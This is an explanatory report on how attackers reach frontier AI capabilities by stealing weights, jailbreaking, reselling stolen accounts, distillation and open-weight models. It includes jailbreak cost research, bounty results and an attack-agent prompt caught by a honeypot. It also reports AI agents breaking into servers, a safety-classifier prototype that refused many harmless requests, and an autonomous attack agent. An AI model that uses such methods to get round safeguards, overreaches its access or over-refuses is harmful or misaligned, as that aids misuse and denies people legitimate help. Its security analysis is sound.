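# Stealing Frontier Model Weights or Abusing Model Access: What Each Costs an Attacker

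## What routes can an attacker take to a frontier model's abilities?

A frontier model is an artificial-intelligence model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their frontier models but keep most of them on machines they control. They also try to stop customers from using the models for fraud, hacking or weapons work. An attacker who wants such help can try to get past the public version's refusals, use another person's account, train an imitation, settle for a model that its developer gives away, or steal the original. How much protection each route calls for depends on what it costs the attacker and what the attacker ends up with.

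### Weights, inference and access

Language models are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the network makes mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the strength of each connection a weight. The model weights are all of these learned numbers together, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware and software can run the model.

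A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, according to RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect them. RAND focused on the weights because they are the product of the computing power, data and research that make a model expensive to build. The architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together, is much less information, and more people inside a company need to know it. RAND also thinks a thief might work it out from the weights.

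Inference means running a trained model to produce output. When a customer asks a question, the provider's computers break the text into tokens (pieces of words, which providers count to measure and price use), run them through the weights and send back an answer. API access means using a model through an account or a key while the weights stay on the provider's servers. An API (application programming interface) is a channel one program uses to send requests to another.

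Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of openness for models. Only the developer can use the most closed models. The public can use the next group through a single app, outside software can call the group after that, and customers can also fine-tune the last group, which means training the models further on examples they choose. The provider keeps the weights in all of these cases. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, although its licence may restrict what people do with it and the developer often keeps the training data and code private.

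### What stands between a user and a harmful answer

Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that a provider uses to prevent misuse. In refusal training, which happens before release, human raters or other AI models judge the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer, including a refusal when the request is harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a January 2026 paper on monitors for Google's Gemini models, describes refusal training as the first line of defence but too weak to prevent all misuse by itself.

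Providers therefore add filters, separate programs that check a customer's request, the model's answer or both, and flag what looks unsafe. Such filters are now standard on frontier models, according to the same paper. They also slow the service and use extra computing power, so the paper explores less computationally demanding monitors that read the model's internal activity instead of the text.

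A provider can monitor many exchanges together, so it can detect misuse when thousands of variations of an innocent-looking request arrive from hundreds of accounts. It can then close the accounts, change its filters and inform the authorities. Anthropic banned and reported accounts after discovering that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

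These layers let some attackers through and block some legitimate users. The November 2025 update in Bengio's series, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), gives a success rate of about half for sophisticated attackers who have ten attempts. That figure appears to come from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, so it is weak evidence of how well the filters around a chemistry question would hold. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, guardrails on advanced closed models blocked its investigators' reverse-engineering work as a suspected attack. The investigators used open-weight models instead.

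An attacker who runs a stolen copy of the weights on their own machine avoids the provider's filters, monitoring and bans, because those run on the provider's systems. Refusal training is part of the weights, so the copy includes it, but the attacker can train it away.

### Five routes

An attacker can open an ordinary account and jailbreak the model. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemistry or hacking. A successful attacker can use the provider's current model, but it runs on the provider's hardware, where the provider can monitor the use. Bengio and colleagues describe a contest in which developers train their models against known attacks while attackers look for new ones. A crowd-sourced effort in 2025 gathered over 60,000 successful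 attacks on leading models. Those attacks broke the companies' rules on model behaviour in general, so the number does not measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak that gives dependable help with something dangerous.

A second route is to use an account in somebody else's name. The attacker may steal a customer's login or key, rent access from a reseller, or open accounts with false details. This gets round checks on identity and country, and the attacker loses little if the account is banned. It does not weaken refusals or filters, so an attacker with harmful requests still needs a jailbreak unless the account belongs to a vetted access programme. These programmes give checked users abilities that the provider withholds from the public. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes an organised trade in fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell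 commercial access to Claude in China, so proxy services there resell it through networks of these accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once, and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. An attacker distills a competitor's model by collecting its answers in bulk. Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges and DeepSeek for a little over 150,000. Three American agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) have since made a similar accusation against those companies and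 three more, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, according to *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Defense One, September 2026).

The distiller ends up owning a different set of weights that imitates the original, and it is hard to establish from outside how close the imitation is. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (April 2026) reports Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones, which leaves open how closely they do. Anthropic expects illicit copies to lack the original's safeguards, but it competes with the companies it accuses, and its attributions rest largely on records that outsiders cannot inspect.

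An attacker can take an open-weight model without deceiving anyone. They download the files, run them on private or rented machines, and can remove the refusals by further training or get a copy from someone who has already done so. The developer cannot see how the model is used, and cannot recall it because anyone may have kept a copy. The drawback is that the best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year on prominent tests. Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed frontier models in certain categories.

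The remaining route is to steal the weights of a closed model. RAND lists 38 ways to do this, from bribing staff to compromising suppliers. The list includes distillation because RAND counts mimicry of the weights along with theft. RAND also sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, describes these classes as ranging from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced states. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND study. A successful thief gets the original model without the provider's filters and monitoring, and can retrain it at will.

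Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. This record is a poor guide to what states have done, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

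### What to compare

Fixed cost is what an attacker pays once to gain access, and running cost is what they pay for each unit of use. One can be low while the other is high, and which is larger overall depends on how much the attacker uses the model. An account holder pays the provider's prices or lets a victim pay them, while someone who holds the weights needs hardware to run them. Fixed cost also depends on what the attacker already owns. RAND warns against pricing an attack as if every attacker had to build it from nothing, because states maintain tools and teams that they reuse, so each additional target adds comparatively little cost.

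The chance of success matters as well as the cost, because a failed attempt still costs money and may alert the defender. RAND asked its experts how likely a single operation was to succeed with each method, and noted that at least one success becomes more likely when many attackers try.

An attacker who uses the model through an account risks detection for as long as the account is in use, because its activity leaves records with the provider. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers at the company by examining the data attached to their requests. An attacker who steals the weights risks detection mainly during the break-in, and RAND notes that most intrusions by the more advanced groups go undiscovered for years. After the break-in, the thief can use the model without the provider seeing anything.

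How long access lasts also depends on the route. A jailbreak works until the provider fixes the weakness, and an account works until the provider closes it. Stolen weights do not expire, although they fall behind as newer models come out.

The two routes can also give an attacker different versions of the model. Attackers who use accounts can switch to the newest public model as soon as it is released. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Someone who steals the weights gets only the version that was on the machine, but that may be an unreleased model that no customer account can reach.

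### Two attackers, two answers

The cheapest route depends on what the attacker wants. A fraudster who needs phishing emails, which trick people into giving away their passwords, can get them from a model well behind the frontier. These emails are hard for a filter to detect because a good one looks very like a real email from a bank. If the provider closes the fraudster's account, the fraudster can open another. Since an ordinary account or a free downloadable model is enough, breaking into an AI company for the same text would be a waste of effort.

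Stealing the weights could be the cheapest route for a state intelligence service that wants to search foreign software for weaknesses, secretly and for years, even though theft requires the most at the start. Every request the service sent through an account would show the provider what it was working on, and a ban could interrupt an operation. The service can also spread a large fixed cost over heavy use, and it may already employ people who can carry out the break-in.

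Even then the answer is uncertain, because an open-weight model on the service's own computers offers the same secrecy without a break-in. Theft adds only the closed model's lead over the best open-weight one. If that lead stays under a year, open-weight models will catch up with the stolen weights within about a year of the original's release, and a service that wants to stay ahead for longer will have to steal again.

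## What does it cost to find a jailbreak that works reliably?

Someone planning a chemical attack or a break-in to a company network has many questions, and a jailbreak that works on the first may fail on the second, so they want a universal jailbreak. Finding one is a fixed cost, but the attacker must search again whenever the provider blocks what they found. Researchers have measured this cost in dollars of model use, hours of expert work and prize money.

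### The FAR.AI tests

The most detailed dollar figures come from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four flagship models in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They also tested three slightly older models from the same companies.

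The team assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests ask for technical details that have little innocent use, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half openly state a harmful purpose. As a baseline, the team sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, which rarely produced a harmful answer. Claude Fable 5 never gave one, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so on one request, and Grok 4.5 did so on 15.

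The team then built jailbreak candidates by combining 67 techniques, most adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. They drew 1,000 at random from more than 100 million valid combinations, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) put together another 500 by hand.

Running every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested candidates in three stages, scoring each combination of candidate, model and domain separately. A candidate first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests from a domain. Survivors then had to succeed on at least half of 24 new requests. In the last stage, the team tested the remaining candidates on all 72 requests in the domain and counted a candidate as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them (54 requests).

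An AI model scored the answers, counting one as a success only if it complied with the request, addressed the attacker's goal and contained at least half of the harmful content on a checklist for that request. Its scores matched the team's own judgements on 89% of 600 answers. The model wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so the counts that follow are more likely to be too low than too high.

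Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 (about 6% of candidates) and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (about 2%). The red-teamer's 500 hand-built candidates produced 385 for Grok (about 77%) and 231 for Gemini (about 46%). Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Timm and colleagues estimate what an attacker using random search would pay for model use before finding one universal jailbreak:

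| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

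"Over $14,200" means that the team found no universal jailbreak.

Biology is the exception for the two weaker models, and the baseline test suggests why. All four providers blocked at least 80% of the biological requests before their models had written anything. Google and SpaceXAI blocked none of the cyber requests this way, and Google blocked almost none of the chemical ones. Both companies seem to have put their filters where they feared misuse most. Early blocking can't fully explain the results, since OpenAI blocked under 3% of the chemical requests and GPT-5.6 Sol still resisted the jailbreaks.

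The scorer could also most easily have got the biology result wrong, because it missed a third of the 60 real biological jailbreaks in the team's check. If it missed a third everywhere, a candidate that worked on every biology request would have scored about 67% and failed the 75% bar. The check was small, and the scorer can still detect some universal jailbreaks in biology, since it passed ten for the older Grok 4.3. Still, "none found in biology" is weaker evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resist these jailbreaks than the table suggests.

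### How the dollar figures work

Timm and colleagues picture a thrifty attacker who works through a pile of candidates in random order. The attacker tries each one on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. The attacker then tests each survivor on many more requests and stops at the first one that proves universal. The expected bill is

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N ÷ W) × R

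The first term, c, is the average price of one attempt: the tokens that the attacker sends and receives, at the provider's prices.

The bracket gives the average number of attempts per candidate. Every candidate gets eight attempts, and the share s that passes the screen gets 95 more, since the first eight count towards the 103 needed for confirmation. A standard sample-size calculation gives 103 as the smallest number of attempts at which a candidate with a true success rate of exactly 75%, the bar, would pass no more than 5% of the time, while a candidate with a true success rate of 85% would pass at least 80% of the time.

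The attacker can expect to go through N ÷ W candidates, where N is the number tested and W is the sum of each candidate's chance of passing both the screen and the confirmation. Before calculating those chances, the team marks down mediocre candidates. A success rate of 50% or less counts as zero, 90% or more counts as 100%, and rates in between follow a sliding scale. A candidate that works exactly 75% of the time counts as about 74%, giving it slightly better than a one-in-three chance of passing the 103 attempts.

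R corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 when the successful candidates have nothing in common and grows as they share more ingredients. It is the most debatable term, because an attacker who draws at random from a fixed pool reaches the first success just as quickly whether or not the successes resemble each other. The correction is easier to defend as caution, since a success rate based on one trick is a less reliable estimate than one based on ten.

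Suppose an attempt costs $0.05, 10% of candidates pass the screen, and one candidate in 100 is universal. Each candidate then takes an average of 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, or about $0.88. On average, the attacker has to test 100 candidates, which costs about $88 if none are near-duplicates. If near-duplicates raise R to 2, the cost doubles to $175.

Screening saves the attacker a lot of money. In the same example, an attacker who skipped it and ran all 103 attempts on every candidate would pay $515. In the team's own figures, skipping screening raises the chemical price from $102 to $719 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team also varied the other settings, such as the 75% bar and the size of the confirmation test. This changed the dollar figures, sometimes by a lot, but never the ranking of the models.

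The formula breaks down where the team found no working jailbreak, because W is then close to zero and the calculated cost approaches infinity. For those cases, they use the rule of thumb that if none of n trials succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. They calculate the cost at that rate and report it as a lower bound.

The floor is less trustworthy than the other numbers. It is $14,200 in all twelve cases, though an attempt probably doesn't cost the same on four companies' models. It is also the same for the attacker who skips screening, who should pay far more. The floor is safer to read as a single rough limit on what this test could detect than as a price for any particular model. It also applies only to random search through these 67 techniques. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published by AI Frontiers and apparently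 co-written by one of the leaderboard's researchers, describes a counterexample, a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### Why $58 and $278 are different numbers

FAR.AI's best-known figures are lower than those in the table. Timm and colleagues also report that a universal jailbreak cost an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team divided what it spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies that it spent roughly $3,700 to find 63 for Grok and $5,000 to find 18 for Gemini.

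An average of this kind divides the total cost by dozens of successes, though an attacker needs only one, and it counts ten variations on one trick as ten separate jailbreaks. It also leaves out most of the statistical checking that the formula includes in the attacker's cost. The formula's figures are closer to what an attacker would pay to be sure of the result.

The two methods can give different answers about which domain is weakest. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber, its cheapest domain. The formula gives $206 for cyber, making it Grok's most expensive domain outside biology. That would happen if many of the cyber jailbreaks were very similar to one another, or if many only just met the threshold. The $24 is below the overall average of $58 because a jailbreak that works in several domains counts once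 in the overall average but also once in the average for each of those domains.

The launch post also overstates what $58 buys by presenting it as enough for an attack that worked in every domain FAR.AI tested. In the full results, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology, and most of the universal jailbreaks from random search worked in only one domain.

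FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as companies release new models. In November 2026 the launch post still named only the four models from July, although OpenAI and Google had both released newer ones. The prices above are therefore from July 2026.

### Hours of expert work

Model usage fees are a poor measure of a skilled attacker's costs because the main expense is the expert. If three quarters of an expert's candidate jailbreaks work, the first or second will probably succeed, and confirming it with 103 attempts at the example's five cents each costs about $5.

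The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures safeguards by how long its own specialists take to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Institute researcher Davies gives what look like the underlying times, 10 minutes for one model and 7 hours for the other, a ratio of 42.

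At an assumed rate of $200 an hour for an expert, those times come to about $33 for the less-defended model and $1,400 for the better-defended one. The rate is only an illustration, because few people can do this work and fewer would do it for a terrorist.

The 40-fold figure also doesn't apply to all misuse. The Institute found that the models with the strongest safeguards take longer to break for some kinds of request than for others, and Davies puts the time at 5 hours for help with biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Providers have concentrated on the dangers they consider worst, as the biology column in FAR.AI's table also suggests, so an attacker with a less alarming request may find the models much easier to break.

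The Institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. Davies also found that differences in general capability account for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks. He attributes the improvement to engineering effort. Timm and colleagues reach a similar view, noting that Anthropic and OpenAI had each spent a year or more refining layered defences before the July tests.

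FAR.AI's result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't contradict the Institute's record of breaking everything. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack according to the model's responses, which they say can work especially well against the best-defended models but cost much more to run. Their test shows that cheap, automated attacks had stopped working on these two models by July 2026, but not what a patient specialist would need to break them.

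### Bounties and crowds

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to recognise dangerous chemical, biological and similar content. The company invited many outsiders to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody found one that drew out answers as detailed as an unprotected model's on most of the target questions. However, the prototype also refused many harmless requests, which was a serious flaw.

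Anthropic then opened a more practical version of its Constitutional Classifiers to the public for a week in February 2025. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and the company paid out $55,000. The next generation came in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei, Wang et al., 2026) reports that in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's.

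These thousands of hours are not comparable with the Institute's seven, because Anthropic added up the hours of everyone who tried, including many who were unlikely to succeed, while the Institute timed specialists who succeeded. The ratio therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's filters were hundreds of times stronger. The prize money is also a poor measure of cost, because most participants earn nothing and a criminal buyer might pay far more than a company offers. The tests were not independent either, since Anthropic ran them on its own product.

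Gray Swan, an AI safety company that runs public red-teaming contests, has newer figures from outside the model developers. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models in a November 2026 contest and broke a model 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke a model at least once, and they averaged more than 130 breaks each. This concentration of skill in a minority fits the gap between FAR.AI's random candidates and its expert's. Break rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes across 19 contests since September 2024.

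The company also runs set tests on each new model, using attacks that it draws from these contests. These are its results for three models from November 2026:

| Model | Chance that one attempt succeeds, chemical | Chance that one attempt succeeds, biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 70 tries to get one chemical answer from GPT-6.2 Astra and about 16 to get one biological answer from Gemini 4 Neon. Attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures should need fewer. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

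Gray Swan counted a single harmful answer as a break, while FAR.AI required success on three quarters of a domain. A model could easily fail some of Gray Swan's tests and still show no universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's. Which measure matters more depends on the attacker. Someone missing one fact can tolerate a 2% success rate and many retries, but someone who needs guidance through a long project can't, especially if the provider is watching for repeated attempts.

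Another index, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026), scores models on how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It also tests whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques. Like Gray Swan's figures, its scores measure refusals and don't translate directly into a price.

### What these prices leave out

All of the dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's equipment. This includes the collection of techniques, the software that combines them, the automatic scorer and the test requests, which outside specialists had to check. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone without this equipment, the figures show which models are harder to break than others, but not what breaking one would cost. An attacker who knows little chemistry would struggle to write a hundred good chemical weapons questions, and even more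 to tell whether the answers met the standard.

A real attacker, however, may not need to confirm with statistical confidence that a jailbreak works on 75% of a domain. A criminal can stop as soon as the model starts answering the questions that matter to them, which might take far fewer than 103 attempts. This could push the cost below FAR.AI's figures, at least for an attacker who already has good techniques.

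FAR.AI's formula also leaves out the cost of accounts banned during the search. The worked example involves about 1,750 attempts, nearly all of them requests for help with the same kind of weapon or attack, and a provider's monitoring could well catch them. This matters more for a model such as Claude Fable 5, where the provider blocked every baseline request immediately and could presumably have recorded each one.

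A jailbreak may not last, because providers patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues therefore expected copied prompts to do badly and adapted the techniques instead. An attacker who has to repeat an $88 search every month pays a little over $1,000 a year, which is still cheap, but later searches may cost more than the first if the provider learns from each one. Near-duplicates matter here too, and more clearly than in the formula, because one fix can block every jailbreak that relies on the same trick.

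Companies have begun to assess jailbreaks on more than the cost of finding them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a draft rating scheme in November 2026 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from zero to three, for how much ability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. FAR.AI's dollar figures measure only ease of discovery, though the 75% bar partly accounts for how many kinds of attack a jailbreak covers. The cost of discovery doesn't determine how easy a jailbreak is to use, so one that took a specialist a month to find could be simple enough to pass round on a forum.

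### Are jailbroken answers worse?

A jailbroken model might comply but give poor answers. The account route would then be less attractive than its price suggests, because the attacker would be paying for a weaker model than the provider advertises.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much worse a model's answers get after a jailbreak. This is hard to measure on weapons questions because testing whether a recipe works would be dangerous. The researchers instead trained models to refuse harmless questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, then jailbroke the models and graded their answers. Accuracy fell by widely varying amounts depending on the jailbreak, and by 92% in the worst case.

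If a loss on that scale were normal, FAR.AI's prices would mean little. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific, relevant and detailed enough for a specialist to judge, but not whether they were correct. A jailbroken model could have passed with a detailed but wrong answer about a chemical process.

Timm and colleagues don't think this undermines their results. They cite *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang, Bao and Wei, 2026), which found that the tax disappears as models become more capable. The two findings are compatible. A jailbreak usually buries the request under extra instructions or distracting material, and a weak model may lose track of the actual problem while a strong one copes with both. If that is the reason, the tax was real for the models of early 2025 but has shrunk since, and the newer result is the better guide for an attacker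 who wants a frontier model.

The size of the tax in the earlier work depended heavily on the jailbreak, so even if the average is near zero, a particular jailbreak could still have a large one. The jailbreaks that survive on the best-defended models may also be the most contorted, and those could carry a higher tax than the simple ones that work on Grok 4.5. Nobody has yet published a test that measures both what a jailbreak costs to find and how accurate the resulting answers are on the same models. FAR.AI plans for later versions of its leaderboard to include more testing of what jailbroken models can do.

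The Frontier Model Forum's draft gives the most weight to the ability an attacker gains from a jailbreak, and that score limits the rest of the rating. A jailbreak scores zero if the attacker could get the same help from existing tools or a less protected model, and three if the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. An attacker choosing between stealing weights and jailbreaking should care about the same thing. If jailbreaking really takes almost nothing away from a frontier model's performance, then a few hundred dollars or a day of expert work can get an attacker nearly the same answers as an unprotected copy of the model, for as long as the account and the jailbreak last.

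## What do stolen, rented and fraudulent accounts cost?

A jailbreak works only through an account. An attacker who opens one honestly pays for every token and gives the provider a name to ban or report, so many attackers use somebody else's account or a made-up person's. They can steal keys, buy access from resellers, register under false names, take over a company's cloud account or use a model server that its owner left open to the internet. Security companies call the theft of model access LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs). Most public figures on it come from companies that sell protection against it and so have a reason to publicise the worst cases.

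### What resellers charge

A program identifies itself to a provider with an API key, a string of characters the provider uses to determine whom to bill. A reseller gathers many keys and accounts into a pool and passes its customers' requests through them. The customers pay the reseller, often in cryptocurrency, and never deal with the provider.

Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, its incident-response business, described one such service in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), it charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. The researchers believe the service can profit at that price only by using stolen keys.

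In May 2026, resellers in China usually charged about one yuan (roughly 14 cents) for tokens that cost a dollar from the provider, a saving of about 86%, according to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. In August 2026, *Free tokens for sale*, a study by the login software company Okta, described a service with 872 active users that charges 5–15% of the official price per token. Techzine's *Google: hackers built an attack campaign in six hours using AI* mentions a smaller discount, from an operation that resold hijacked access at 40 to 60% below retail.

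The lowest price is the least certain. In *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, skybrian quotes an offer of $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (about $60), or less than two cents per dollar of credit. The quoted passage gives a different conversion, apparently because of a mix-up between yuan and dollars.

Resellers can undercut the provider because they pay little for what they sell. The service in Okta's example used the $100 credit that Amazon gives new cloud customers, and another service claimed to use startup credits, which can reach $350,000 at Google. Qian also lists smaller sign-up credits, other people's unused quotas, and flat-rate $200 subscriptions that a reseller divides among several customers. Willison (2026) lists stolen credit cards and customer-support bots that anyone can use as a free model. The software that manages the pool of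 accounts is free and open source, which keeps the reseller's fixed cost low.

Resellers may also sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Several Chinese developers cited by Qian say that resellers use cheap tokens to attract customers and make their profit from selling these records, but nobody has verified how common this is.

Buyers don't always get the model they pay for. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a March 2026 academic study, identified 17 resellers whose services researchers had used in 187 papers. It audited three of them and found evidence that some were passing off other models as the advertised ones. According to Qian, the study found that access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the official version. An attacker who needs frontier-level help has to factor in that risk, because a cheap subscription to the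 wrong model is worth little to them.

Prices for individual stolen accounts are harder to find. Google reported in September 2026 that average marketplace prices had more than doubled during the year, but neither Techzine nor SecurityBrief gives the prices. Kasada, which sells defences against bots, counted sales rather than prices, and found that sales of paid AI accounts on the criminal markets it watches rose from six a day to 3,845 a day in the first quarter of 2026. Asking prices can also mislead. Okta found a seller who wanted $40 for an account that would supposedly become a paid membership after its free trial, but the offer was a scam.

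### Who pays for a stolen key

Some stolen access is free, because criminals who use malware to copy saved logins from infected computers give away part of what they steal to advertise the rest. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined one such giveaway from 2 August 2026, with data from 5,871 infected machines. The giveaway contained 24 API keys that still worked, about one for every 245 machines, for Google Gemini, OpenAI and two other services. It also contained 561 Anthropic login tokens, which keep a browser signed in, and 164 of them had not expired.

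The provider bills the victim at its own prices for everything the thief used, which can be far more than the thief paid or earned. Google and Mandiant saw charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes them as saying that the total reached $1 million at some organisations before the attackers lost access. A thief who supplied the $60-a-month service made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim owing nearly $1 million. At one yuan per dollar of tokens, the same usage would have sold for about $140,000.

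Smaller customers have also reported losses. A Polish taxi-dispatch company says in *$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* (2026) that somebody sent just over a million requests through its account in 90 minutes on 10 July 2026. The charges averaged about 1.3 cents a request, compared with nearly $2 a call in the Mandiant case, so the number of requests is a poor guide to how much the thief got. The company says Google's billing review found no evidence of abuse, which leaves it responsible for the charges. Tech Newsday's *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access* cites a Reddit user who reported $82,314 in charges over two days on an account that usually spent $180 a month. Nobody outside these companies has confirmed either figure.

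A company can face such a bill even if it doesn't use AI services. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's cloud AI services were off until the intruders turned them on.

### Unprotected servers

Many people run models on their own machines, often with Ollama, a free program for open-weight models. Some leave the server open to the internet, so strangers can use the model while the owner pays for the hardware and electricity. Sysdig, a cloud security company, reported in June 2026 that researchers had counted about 175,000 such servers in more than 130 countries. Most presumably offer only models an attacker could download anyway, so their main attraction is free, anonymous computing power. A gateway, which passes requests on to a company's paid accounts, is more useful to an attacker because it may give access to a frontier model.

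Security researchers study this traffic with honeypots, decoy servers that look like unprotected AI services. In October 2026, the security company Symantec published results from a honeypot that logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most of those requests were looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files, so the total reflects how many people are looking for access more than how many attacks they launch.

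The more important finding was the full working prompt of an attack agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a series of actions. Its operators sent the prompt to the decoy over the summer because they mistook the decoy for a real model. The prompt contained instructions to find vulnerable computers, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. Its operators supply only the tools and the instructions, and the owner of whichever model they find pays to run it.

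The operators had also included a jailbreak for commercial models. The decoy ran none of the instructions, so the episode doesn't show that the agent works. An agent that depends on whatever model it finds would also sometimes be using a weak one. But other decoys have caught similar tools. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* reports that three operators tried to run hacking software on its decoy servers between March and May 2026. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a decoy that appeared on a public search engine for internet devices within three hours and received its first probes an hour later.

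### What the provider can see

When a request uses a stolen key, the provider sees the victim's account and payment details. If it came through a reseller, the provider also sees the network address of the reseller's server instead of the attacker's. Banning the account punishes the victim and lets the attacker move to another key. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, adds that stolen AI access makes it harder for investigators to trace an attack to its source.

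The provider's filters still check each request from these accounts, but the provider can no longer link a request to a person, and often can't link one request to the next. A reseller spreads one customer's requests over many accounts and mixes them with other customers' requests. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a May 2026 case in which many of the requests passing through a hijacked cloud account seemed to come from a reseller's customers.

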